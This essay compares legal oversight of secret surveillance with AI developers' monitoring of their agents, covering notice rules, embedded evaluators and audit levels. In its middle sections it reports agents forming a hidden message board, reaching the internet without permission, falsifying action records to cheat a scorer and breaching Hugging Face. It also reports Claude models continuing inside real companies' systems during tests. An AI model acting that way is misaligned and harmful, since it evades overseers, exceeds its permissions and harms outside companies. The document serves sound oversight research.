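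In a statement that month, he complained that the administration had never given members a chance to approve or disapprove of the programme, and that it had restricted information so tightly that they could not oversee it meaningfully. Giving members a lawyer and a copy of the legal opinion would have resolved the complaint about information, but not the one about approval, because the statute that governs the committees doesn't give them the right to approve anything.

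Defenders answer that a wider briefing would have put a sensitive operation at risk. They add that members could take concerns to the President or congressional leaders, and could use Congress's power over funding. Hayden denied that he had simply flipped through slides, and said the briefings lasted as long as anyone had questions. He told the inspectors general that nobody at any briefing had suggested the NSA stop.

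Hayden's account is compatible with Rockefeller's. Rockefeller didn't ask Cheney to end the programme. He wrote that he couldn't judge it, and a senator in that position is unlikely to demand an end to something the government describes as protection against another terrorist attack. The members Hayden describes may have stayed silent partly because of the conditions under which they listened. Some may also have understood the programme and supported it.

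The defenders' point about money was correct in law, but Rockefeller could not have cut funds without votes from senators who knew nothing about the programme. He could perhaps have told the rest of his committee, since no statute clearly stopped him, but he would have been testing an unwritten convention on one of the most secret programmes in the government.

### The objection that changed the programme

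Government lawyers had more success. Until 2003 John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who advised on the programme, and even the head of that office didn't know about it. After Yoo left, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith read his opinions. They found that Yoo had argued that the surveillance law didn't cover wartime operations, but had not mentioned a provision that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war. That provision suggested Congress had thought about wartime and meant the law to apply.

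In March 2004, Goldsmith, Philbin and James Comey, who was standing in for the sick Attorney General, refused to support parts of the programme. No law required the department to certify it. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, signed in the department's place, and the President renewed the programme. Several senior officials at the department and the FBI came close to resigning, and the White House then agreed to change the programme.

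These officials worked for the same executive branch that ran the programme, so they were not independent overseers. But they had no formal veto, and their case is the clearest American example of an objection changing a secret interception programme. They could read the legal opinions and discuss them with one another. The White House also wanted their approval. Gonzales told the inspectors general that this approval reassured the NSA and the companies that helped the agency, and that it would have political value if Congress investigated. Mass resignations would also have been hard to keep quiet.

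As a senator, Rockefeller shared the Senate's power over spending, but he didn't have the legal opinions or anyone qualified to explain them. If a committee lawyer had read Yoo's work in 2002, the missing provision might have been discovered more than a year earlier. The President could still have ignored any objection, but he would have known that members of Congress understood the problem.

### Is a silent overseer complicit?

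On 10 March 2004, during the dispute with the Justice Department, the White House called the congressional leaders to an emergency meeting. Gonzales later claimed their consensus was that the programme should continue. *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Nancy Pelosi's office, states that Pelosi, Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, disputed this. It also states that Pelosi had written to Hayden with concerns in October 2001. Nobody from the Justice Department was invited to the March meeting, so the leaders could not question the people who thought parts of the programme were unlawful.

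The leaders had no power to approve the programme, but the White House could still cite their approval. Congress had partly invited this. In its report on the 1980 law, the committee hoped that consultation would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions". People who share that burden can expect some of the blame if a decision turns out badly.

The charges of powerlessness and complicity weaken each other, though, because we don't normally blame people for failing to stop something they couldn't stop. If the leaders could have told their committees or tried to cut off the money, they deserve some blame for not trying, but then they were not powerless. A veto also wouldn't remove the risk of complicity, since a judge who approves a bad warrant is more responsible for it than a senator who only heard about it.

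Part of the objection still stands, because an operator can use even a powerless overseer to make an operation look respectable. An overseer who refuses to attend a briefing avoids this but learns nothing, and one who attends has to live with the secret, as Lord Beith feared the Speaker would. A written protest is a better answer. Rockefeller's letter made it hard to claim that he had endorsed the programme, although it stayed in an envelope for more than two years while the surveillance continued.

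For covert actions briefed only to the eight leaders, the law now requires the President to record which of them he told and when, but not what they replied. Adding their written objections to that record would take very little work and would have helped settle the argument about the March 2004 meeting. It would help more if somebody besides the President, perhaps the agency's inspector general, received a copy and could check whether anyone had answered the objections.

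### Poor notice or no veto?

One way to tell whether poor notice or too little power caused a failure is to imagine that the overseers had received early and complete notice and had lawyers to advise them, but still could not refuse. Poor notice was at fault if these changes would probably have prevented the failure or given the overseers a fair chance of preventing it. If their position would have been much the same, they needed more power.

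| What went wrong | With good notice but no veto | With a veto but the same notice |
|---|---|---|
| Congress never heard about the Iranian arms sales | Members could have objected or tried to block the money | Members could not have refused a plan they didn't know about |
| The committee got inadequate warning of the harbour mining | It could have objected beforehand | It could have refused only if the mining needed separate approval |
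| Leaders couldn't assess the surveillance programme | Lawyers could have tested the government's argument | Leaders would have voted on a programme they didn't understand |
| A President overrules a well-informed objection | The operation continues | The operation stops |

Only the last row is a pure case for a veto, and the American record has few examples of it. The refusal of the Justice Department's lawyers comes close, because they knew the details and the President at first went ahead anyway. He then gave way even though they had no veto. Rockefeller's letter is a less clear example, because he complained that he didn't know enough to decide.

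When Congress as a whole debated the surveillance, it passed a 2008 law that let the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, under procedures that the surveillance court reviews. A well-informed Congress might therefore have demanded rules for the programme in 2003 rather than an end to it. This is a guess, because by 2008 the public knew about the surveillance and the 2001 attacks were much less recent.

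A veto would also have needed a rule on how many of the eight leaders had to agree to use it. If any one of them could refuse, a single opponent of the President could have blocked every operation. If it took a majority, Rockefeller and his party colleagues would have needed at least one vote from the President's own party. The eight consist of four pairs, each with one majority and one minority member, so with two parties they always split four to four.

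## When AI developers monitor their own systems

In most of the legal cases, a judge, a minister or a President had to authorise the interception, and the argument was about who else should know. An AI developer usually needs nobody else's permission to secretly read what its own systems write, so an outside overseer may be the only independent check.

Developers read the messages their AI agents send one another and log the agents' actions, such as the commands they run. They also read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. A chain of thought isn't addressed to anyone, so reading it is more like reading a private notebook than opening a letter. But an agent that handles a customer's email may copy parts of the email into its chain of thought, where the developer will read them too.

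Much of this monitoring is only partly secret. OpenAI has announced that it monitors its models' reasoning, and later models may learn this from their training data. Developers usually don't tell a model which of its tasks are tests or where the checks are. Pozen recommends that governments do much the same, disclosing that a secret program exists while withholding its details.

### Why a developer hides particular checks

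Suppose a developer wants to know whether a coding agent would delete a log of its own mistake. If the developer tells the agent that staff inspect the logs, and the agent leaves them alone, the developer learns only how the agent behaves when it expects an inspection. Apollo Research tests whether AI models work against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

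In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and put a lot of work into falsifying it. OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their chains of thought, and one wondered in writing whether anyone logged its thoughts.

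METR isn't sure why the models didn't alter their reasoning. But if the models had expected staff to read it, the investigators might have had a much less honest record to work with. This is a decent argument for keeping the details of monitoring from the models, although it rests on one incident. It gives little reason to keep them from everybody, because a developer can claim to have hidden checks that it never runs, and outsiders can't contradict the claim if none of them know the details.

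### Whose words the monitors read

Monitoring an AI agent also means reading what people share with it, because its logs include users' questions and documents as well as employees' instructions. An engineer who tells a coding agent to hurry because she has missed a deadline may not expect the security team to see that.

Monitoring can expose outsiders' secrets, but it can also protect them. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents downloaded four of its private code repositories and obtained some of its passwords and other credentials, so anyone who reads the full record may see another company's secrets. But Hugging Face would also have been much better off if OpenAI had read its agents' messages sooner. With police telephone taps, outsiders rarely have such a reason to want more monitoring.

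Whether the model also has interests is disputed, and there is no agreed way to find out. If it does, deceiving it in a test might wrong it, and reading its reasoning might invade something like privacy. Even if it doesn't, models may not believe true statements from a developer that often deceives them in tests.

### What developers do now

OpenAI gave the most detailed recent account in its August 2026 technical report on the incident. It said its monitoring of chains of thought had focused on coding agents used inside the company and much less on research. It now aims to monitor every task where a model can use tools. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage or data theft. OpenAI is also adding "deception-based tripwires", a general term for bait such as a fake password that no honest task requires, but it hasn't announced where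 they are.

When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts wake a staff member at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the agents' activity.

OpenAI claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so the estimate is OpenAI's own. It warrants some caution. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the same result in March.

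Developers can let outsiders study their monitoring without telling the models how it works. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily shared raw chains of thought and non-public information about how they monitor agents inside their companies.

### The agents' message board

On 12 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the agents shared, asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes and added their own. By the end of May they had a working message board, which helped some of them get on to the internet without permission.

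OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board during a test of their hacking ability. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents overloaded Artifactory on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day and rebuilt it. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise that the agents' messages mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

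The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. The public learned about the earlier messages only in August, when OpenAI executives described them at a security conference in Las Vegas (Fortune, 2026).

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for several hours when it began, over 90 per cent quickly took part. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents. Many had mistakenly been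 given impossible tasks and hoped to learn how the scorer worked so they could cheat it.

OpenAI had in effect kept all the messages on its own servers without reading them, and outsiders could reconstruct most of the conversation because the record survived. The record was imperfect, since about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained actions the agents had disguised, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could see.

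METR's agreement with OpenAI also limited what outsiders could learn. It covered seven questions, which left out the messages in May, the quality of the safeguards and how OpenAI had investigated. Only OpenAI has given an account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which is probably the most important question for anyone designing oversight. In July METR had proposed a much broader kind of investigation that would trace bad behaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder, this could take weeks or months.

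OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. Apart from that limit, METR is satisfied that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions without disclosure. But METR also admits that, while editing, it considered whether a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its decisions.

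### What earlier notice could have added

A duty to give notice of interception wouldn't have applied to the message board, because OpenAI wasn't systematically reading it. A notice listing what OpenAI did monitor might still have been useful, because an overseer could have seen that chain-of-thought monitoring largely left out research, and asked why.

Telling an overseer what the monitoring had found would have been more useful. An overseer who received the alert of 27 June would have had two weeks before the attack to ask why the test was still running, and wouldn't have needed a veto to ask. OpenAI's leaders didn't understand the significance of the board, and a letter from outside might have helped them understand it.

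Telling the overseer might also have done nothing. The staff on call knew about the board and thought the test could continue, and an overseer reading a short summary could easily have agreed. Notice wouldn't have repaired the software either. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the route the agents had used, and within days the agents had found another. If the overseer had understood the danger and failed to persuade anyone, only a power to stop the test would have helped, whereas a veto over reading the agents' messages would have made things worse.

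### Outsiders with a desk in the building

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the first step of his plan as embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company and have continuing access to its systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

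Anthropic announced the first full arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Unlike Senator Rockefeller with his sealed letter, METR may object to these redactions in public, though without revealing what Anthropic removed.

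Anthropic's other evaluators work under tighter limits. Those on the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of Anthropic's partners, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter.

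Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its own overseer, METR, which can only publish and can't order changes as a bank regulator can.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access can include OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR will assess the monitoring of the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Apollo will receive records of behaviour that OpenAI has flagged and how the company responded. Of everything in the two companies' programmes, these records come closest to the notice that would have mattered on 27 June, although Apollo may get them much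 later.

OpenAI sets tighter limits than Anthropic. It restricts Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. OpenAI has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and describe the limits on its work, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

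Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and only to those OpenAI had pre-approved. None can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

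Neither company has announced a duty to tell its evaluators whenever it starts, changes or ends a monitoring programme, or given them the power to stop one. Wide access is a good substitute for notice if the evaluators know what to look for, but six people in a large company may not. They may never ask about a hidden test that nobody has mentioned to them, even if they are allowed to ask about anything.

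Employees could tell the overseer about the monitoring, but that may be risky. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive company information, and it disputed Balesni's account (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Whoever is right, a written duty to notify would make it clearer to employees that passing on certain facts is part of their job and not a leak.

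### Reports to governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A developer that relies on monitoring to manage that risk would have to describe its approach in general terms, but needn't announce a particular monitoring programme before starting it. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these internal risks, normally every three months.

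Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' falsified records may not qualify. The agents were in a test, though not one designed to make them falsify anything, and METR found that the falsification was aimed at the automated scorer, not people.

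The Office of Emergency Services can't stop a model or a monitoring programme. The state's attorney general can sue over violations of SB 53, which carry fines of up to $1 million each. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can punish a company and may change its conduct, but this one came four months after the attack.

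New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows the Californian law but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Developers must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The legislature's original text would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban, so New York's office, like California's, mainly receives information.

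The European Union gives its recipient more power. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice also requires signatories to report on each model and describe its safeguards. A signatory that relies on monitoring should therefore disclose it there, though again in general terms. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal from the market. But these duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the market, so they may not cover an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

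The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by outside experts and for an American government agency with similar authority, able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. The Commission's power and that of Amodei's proposed agency both amount to a veto over the model, but not over monitoring it. A government could sensibly have the power to block a model without the power to block its monitoring.

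No published proposal appears to apply the two-part rule to AI monitoring, which would require a developer to notify an outsider of each monitoring programme without giving that outsider a veto. The case for applying it has to rest on reasoning from the legal examples, and whether it holds depends on what the developer is reading.

### Watching agents for dangerous conduct

Suppose a developer runs 300 research agents that write and test software. The developer wants to read all their messages, but an overseer with a veto refuses because the plan seems badly designed. If the agents keep running, nobody is watching them. The two-part rule fits this case well because a wrong refusal would prevent an unusually large amount of good, and the monitoring does much less harm than tapping a person's telephone, at least if the messages contain little about people.

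A veto would be safer if refusing the monitoring also meant switching off the agents, but the overseer would then decide whether the agents may run at all. There may be good reasons to give somebody that power, but they have little to do with whether the developer may read the messages.

An overseer of AI agents would also often want more monitoring, whereas in the legal cases Queensland's monitor and the French bar mostly want less interception or more conditions on it. The overseer might object that the developer reads the agents' messages but not their reasoning, or watches them only on weekdays. A veto would not help with these objections, because blocking inadequate monitoring would leave even less of it, so the overseer needs a right to a serious answer instead.

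Notifying the overseer of every interception separately would be impractical. OpenAI has gone back over millions of records of models at work, and if a developer sent a notice about each one, the overseer would miss the one that mattered. The developer could instead send one notice for a whole monitoring programme, another when the programme changes, and another when monitoring stops. The last of these might be the most valuable.

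It also matters whether a developer reads chains of thought only to catch misbehaviour or also uses what it finds to train the model. Training against suspicious reasoning may teach a model to write less of it while behaving just as badly, which would ruin the monitoring. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. A developer should tell the overseer if it changes such a policy, even if the monitoring software stays the same.

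### Reading users' conversations

Suppose instead that a developer suspects a journalist of preparing a damaging article. An employee reads the journalist's conversations with the company's chatbot, and the company tells its overseer the same day. If the law or the company's promises to users forbid reading the conversations, telling the overseer doesn't change that. A company in the European Union, for example, needs a legal basis for using personal data and must normally tell people in general terms what it does with the data. Telling the overseer meets neither requirement.

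Britain's old rule on journalists' material shows the risk of telling an overseer too late, because the Commissioner was told only after the agency might have learned who the source was. If a developer wants to read a particular person's conversations without their knowledge, somebody independent should decide beforehand whether to allow it, with an emergency procedure for threats to life.

Automatic checks on everyone's conversations are a harder case. A developer might use software to look for people seeking help with biological weapons, and let staff read only the conversations it flags. Requiring the overseer to approve each reading in advance would be slow, and a refusal could leave a real attack undiscovered. If users know about the checks and the law allows them, it is reasonable for the developer to also tell the overseer how the system works. The overseer could ask how many conversations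 staff read last month and how many turned out to be innocent.

An evaluator who specialises in dangerous AI may be the wrong overseer to tell about covert monitoring. METR's staff at Anthropic can't see customer data, which protects users but also prevents METR from checking whether anyone misuses that data. A data protection authority would be better placed to check. In the European Union, such an authority can order a company to stop using personal data, which is already more power than the two-part rule would give it.

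Monitoring agents still raises some of these questions, because agents' messages contain users' words. These users are in much the same position as Tania Crasnianski, the French lawyer who called a client whose phone was tapped. A developer should at least estimate how much of this material its monitoring collects and limit who may read it.

### Hidden tests of a model

In a hidden test, a developer might place a model in an invented company, give it access to a fake email account and leave a message revealing that staff plan to replace the model. The developer then sees whether the model tries to sabotage the plan. Telling an overseer about the test shouldn't spoil it, as telling the model would.

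Advance notice is especially useful here because it makes bad results harder to hide. If a developer runs ten hidden tests, the model fails three, and the published report describes only the seven it passed, readers cannot know what is missing. An overseer who had received ten notices would ask about the other three. The notice should also record what counts as a failure. Otherwise the developer can decide after seeing a worrying result that the model was only confused.

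The argument against a veto is weaker for tests than for monitoring agents at work, since a test can usually wait a week. But it's hard to see why an overseer would refuse most tests. The best reason would be danger to outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test, and Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got from supposedly sealed tests into other organisations' real systems. Someone who knows computer security should be able to stop a test that isn't properly sealed. That person would judge whether the test is safe to run, and the developer could still tell the overseer about the secrecy without needing its approval.

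People who think a model can be wronged might want someone to have a veto on its behalf, or at least a representative like Sweden's. As an easy first step, a developer could state in each notice to the overseer why it needs to deceive the model and whether it will tell the model afterwards. This would be worth doing for the sake of the model's trust, even if the model has no interests.

### A notice that a developer could use

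A useful notice has to be short enough to write and specific enough to check. For the developer with 300 research agents, it might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | All messages, actions and chains of thought of about 300 research agents. The coding agents that staff use are not covered. |
| Purpose | To detect attempts to leave the test environment or alter logs. We will not use the results to train models or assess staff. |
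| Data | Records may include the names and instructions of about 40 employees. Six people can read them. We delete them after 90 days unless they concern an incident. |
| Start | 9 a.m. on 1 March. We sent this notice on 26 February. |
| Expiry | 31 May, unless we send a new notice with current reasons. |
| Reasons | In February two agents shared a password through a common folder. We will not tell the agents which folders we check, because they might use others. |
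| Reply to objections | The manager who approved the monitoring will answer in writing within five working days, or within one day if the overseer marks the objection urgent. |

The list of what the monitoring leaves out is easy to forget, and it might have been the most useful line in a notice from OpenAI in May. The expiry date means someone has to decide whether the reasons still apply, much as American law requires the White House to justify a restricted briefing again after 180 days. But the monitoring of dangerous agents shouldn't stop automatically when the letter expires, because forgetting to renew it would then have the same effect as a veto. A missed renewal should be reported to the company's board and the overseer at once.

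An overseer without a veto gets most of its influence from the developer's written replies to its objections. French law once required the Prime Minister to explain why he had overruled the surveillance commission, and a developer could do the same when it overrules its overseer. If the overseer thinks the monitoring is too narrow and the manager disagrees, both views are then recorded before anyone knows who was right. The record would also protect the overseer from the accusation that it had silently approved. An overseer should be free to publish how many objections it made and how many led to changes, without giving details.

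In an emergency, the developer should be able to start reading immediately and send the notice within a day. It should report serious findings separately and quickly, since a quarterly notice wouldn't have helped on 27 June.

Keeping the notice secret from the target raises problems that a bar president in Lyon doesn't have. The agents in the Hugging Face incident obtained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's internal systems, so agents may be able to read any notices a developer stores on the same network. If an overseer describes a hidden test in a public report, the description may also end up in the next model's training data. Overseers use AI themselves, too. METR analysed the transcripts partly with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Some of that was probably unavoidable with so much material, but an overseer shouldn't ask a model to summarise the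 notice of a hidden test of that model.

Developers must also face a penalty for failing to send notice. Something like the French rule of nullity could work for hidden tests. A developer couldn't cite a test as evidence that its model is safe unless it had notified the overseer before running it. That penalty would be foolish for the monitoring of dangerous agents, because nobody should ignore evidence of an attack just because the developer didn't send a notice. A fine would be better in those cases, with inspections to find unreported monitoring.

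## When the auditor does the monitoring

Suppose a developer hires an outside auditor to find out whether its research agents tamper with their logs. For three weeks, the auditor secretly copies and reads the agents' messages. The auditor is now the operator of the monitoring, so it can't also be the independent overseer.

An auditor can misuse monitoring much as a developer can. It might read more than it needs, keep customers' data, run a careless test, or pass one developer's secrets to a competitor that it also audits. The developer usually knows about the monitoring and can object, but it may hesitate because it wants a good audit result. When the auditor is checking the developer itself, it can't warn the developer, so the developer can't object beforehand.

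Embedded evaluators can easily slip from overseeing the monitoring into doing it. METR is an overseer if Anthropic tells it what Anthropic's monitors have found, but if METR's staff start reading the agents' messages themselves, they become operators, and somebody else should know what they are doing.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how outside auditors should examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It defines an audit as checking whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper calls for auditors to look at the whole company, because an audit of a well-behaved public chatbot may miss a riskier model that only the staff use.

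They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can use | What could still deceive the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually weeks, sometimes a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems, or any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Detailed safety documents, records of decisions, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, or hidden training runs |
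| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and continuous access to relevant staff communications about safety and security | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware, inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Level 4 was not yet feasible when they wrote, in their view, but they thought it might be by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

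At Level 4, auditors would assume that the developer may be trying hard to cheat. They would continuously monitor how its models behave, where it deploys them and how it uses its computing power, since an unexplained block of computing time could be a secret training run. They would inspect training data and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several teams would work without relying on one another's tools, and employees could earn a reward for revealing computers that the developer had left out of its accounts. The auditors would also attack their own verification systems to find weaknesses.

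At higher levels, the auditor does much more of the monitoring itself. At level 1 it mostly sends questions to a model, but at level 3 it can read what employees write to one another about safety. Brundage and colleagues partly provide for this. At level 3, an oversight body would receive the auditor's unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself, and someone other than the developer would pay. The body could then find misconduct afterwards, but their description of level 3 doesn't require the auditor to tell the body before a particular covert check begins.

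### Hidden from the model, the staff or the company

An auditor that hides its monitoring only from the AI system can have the developer's permission and help. The developer may also agree to limit what it learns. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test questions and results without the auditor's consent. The developer then knows about the test but can't prepare its model for the questions.

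Other checks have to surprise the staff. An auditor might send a fake alert at three in the morning to see whether the people on call stop an experiment. One or two executives could approve this, because it happens on the company's own systems. Their permission doesn't remove employees' legal rights, though, which matter more if the auditor reads engineers' messages. The company could warn all staff that auditors may run drills and read work messages, without saying when, so the warning wouldn't spoil the check.

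Hiding a check from the developer itself is much harder. Suppose the auditor suspects that a company is training an undisclosed model, and wants to see the records in its data centre before anyone can alter them. The company owns the building and the computers, so an auditor who gets in without permission may be breaking the law. Asking for permission that morning would reveal the check. The auditor therefore needs either a law that allows access without the company's consent or consent that the company gave in advance.

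A contract could provide the earlier permission. In January the company might agree to let the auditor inspect any of its data centres once during the year, with two hours' notice. The company has then consented to the inspection without knowing when it will come. In Pozen's terms this is a shallow secret, since the company knows there is a date it hasn't learned.

A legal power would be stronger than a contract, because a company with something to hide can refuse to sign one, cancel it or delay the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that contracts specify when a company may restrict access, and that independent mediators settle disputes quickly. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. This discourages refusal, but an auditor who is refused access still doesn't see the records.

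A contract also covers only the people who can consent under it. A developer can't consent for its customers, or for a stranger whose computer a test reaches by mistake.

The auditor needs less help to test a public chatbot without telling the company, since the auditor can open an ordinary account. But the terms of service may forbid some tests, and the company might suspend the account. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers publish advance permission for good-faith testing. This would again let a company consent without knowing about any particular check.

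### Whom the auditor could tell

The developer's board is a reasonable choice when the auditor is testing a model or running a drill for staff. Directors are rarely among the staff being drilled, and they can ask whether the auditor is reading more than it needs. Brundage and colleagues want them to receive the full audit report. But telling the board could ruin a check for a secret training run, because the chief executive who ordered the run may be a director. The auditor would then be in much the same position as a French judge who must notify the head of the bar about a tap on that person's own phone. Telling only the outside directors is safer, although they have a duty to the company and may feel obliged to consult its lawyers.

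A regulator has much less reason to warn the company, so the auditor could probably tell it about any of these checks. The main risk to secrecy is a public records request. Illinois's new AI safety law partly addresses this by exempting auditors' notes and working papers from the state's Freedom of Information Act if they reach the state. A regulator may also want to act on what it hears. If the auditor reports a suspected hidden training run, it should expect that investigators may arrive the next day and end the covert check, which might be the right decision.

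A second auditor would probably understand the notice best. It could see that a test wasn't properly sealed, or that the plan collected data nobody needed. But there are few qualified auditors, and they compete for the same contracts. If one firm reviews another this year and expects to be reviewed by it next year, both have a reason to be lenient. The first auditor's contract must also allow it to share the developer's secrets with the second. And if the second auditor's staff work at the same developer, they would have to hide the check from people they see every day, as the Speaker would have to hide a wiretap from an MP.

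The auditor could also file a sealed notice with an office that keeps a register of auditors. The office might open it only if someone complained or if it chose the notice for a random inspection. Brundage and colleagues make a related recommendation, that auditors write down their questions and criteria for success before they see any results. A sealed notice is very unlikely to leak, and it stops the auditor from changing its account later, but the office can't object to the plan while the notice stays sealed.

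The best overseer would be a body that supervises auditors and reads their notices. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that has overseen American financial auditors since the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors. Auditors could tell it about a covert check on a developer without spoiling the check, provided nobody on its staff was close to the company. They would have a strong reason to send the notices, because the body could end their careers. It would also receive notices from auditors across the industry, which would have been useful in the summer of 2026.

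### The tests run with Irregular

The company Irregular builds simulated computer networks where AI developers test their models' hacking ability. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the internet during these tests and entered real companies' systems. These incidents are separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest account of who knew what. Anthropic and Irregular both knew about the tests, but neither knew that the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, an error it blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The statement doesn't describe any warning to the three companies whose systems the models entered, and the two that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing.

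The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and halted its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents, which involved six of 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and the three companies on 27 July, within three days of finding the incidents but roughly three months after the first of them. It was still trying to reach one of the companies when it published its statement on 30 July.

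According to Anthropic, one model recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Another suspected it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against reading much into three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. Even so, the models' written reasoning contained a warning that neither company read at the time.

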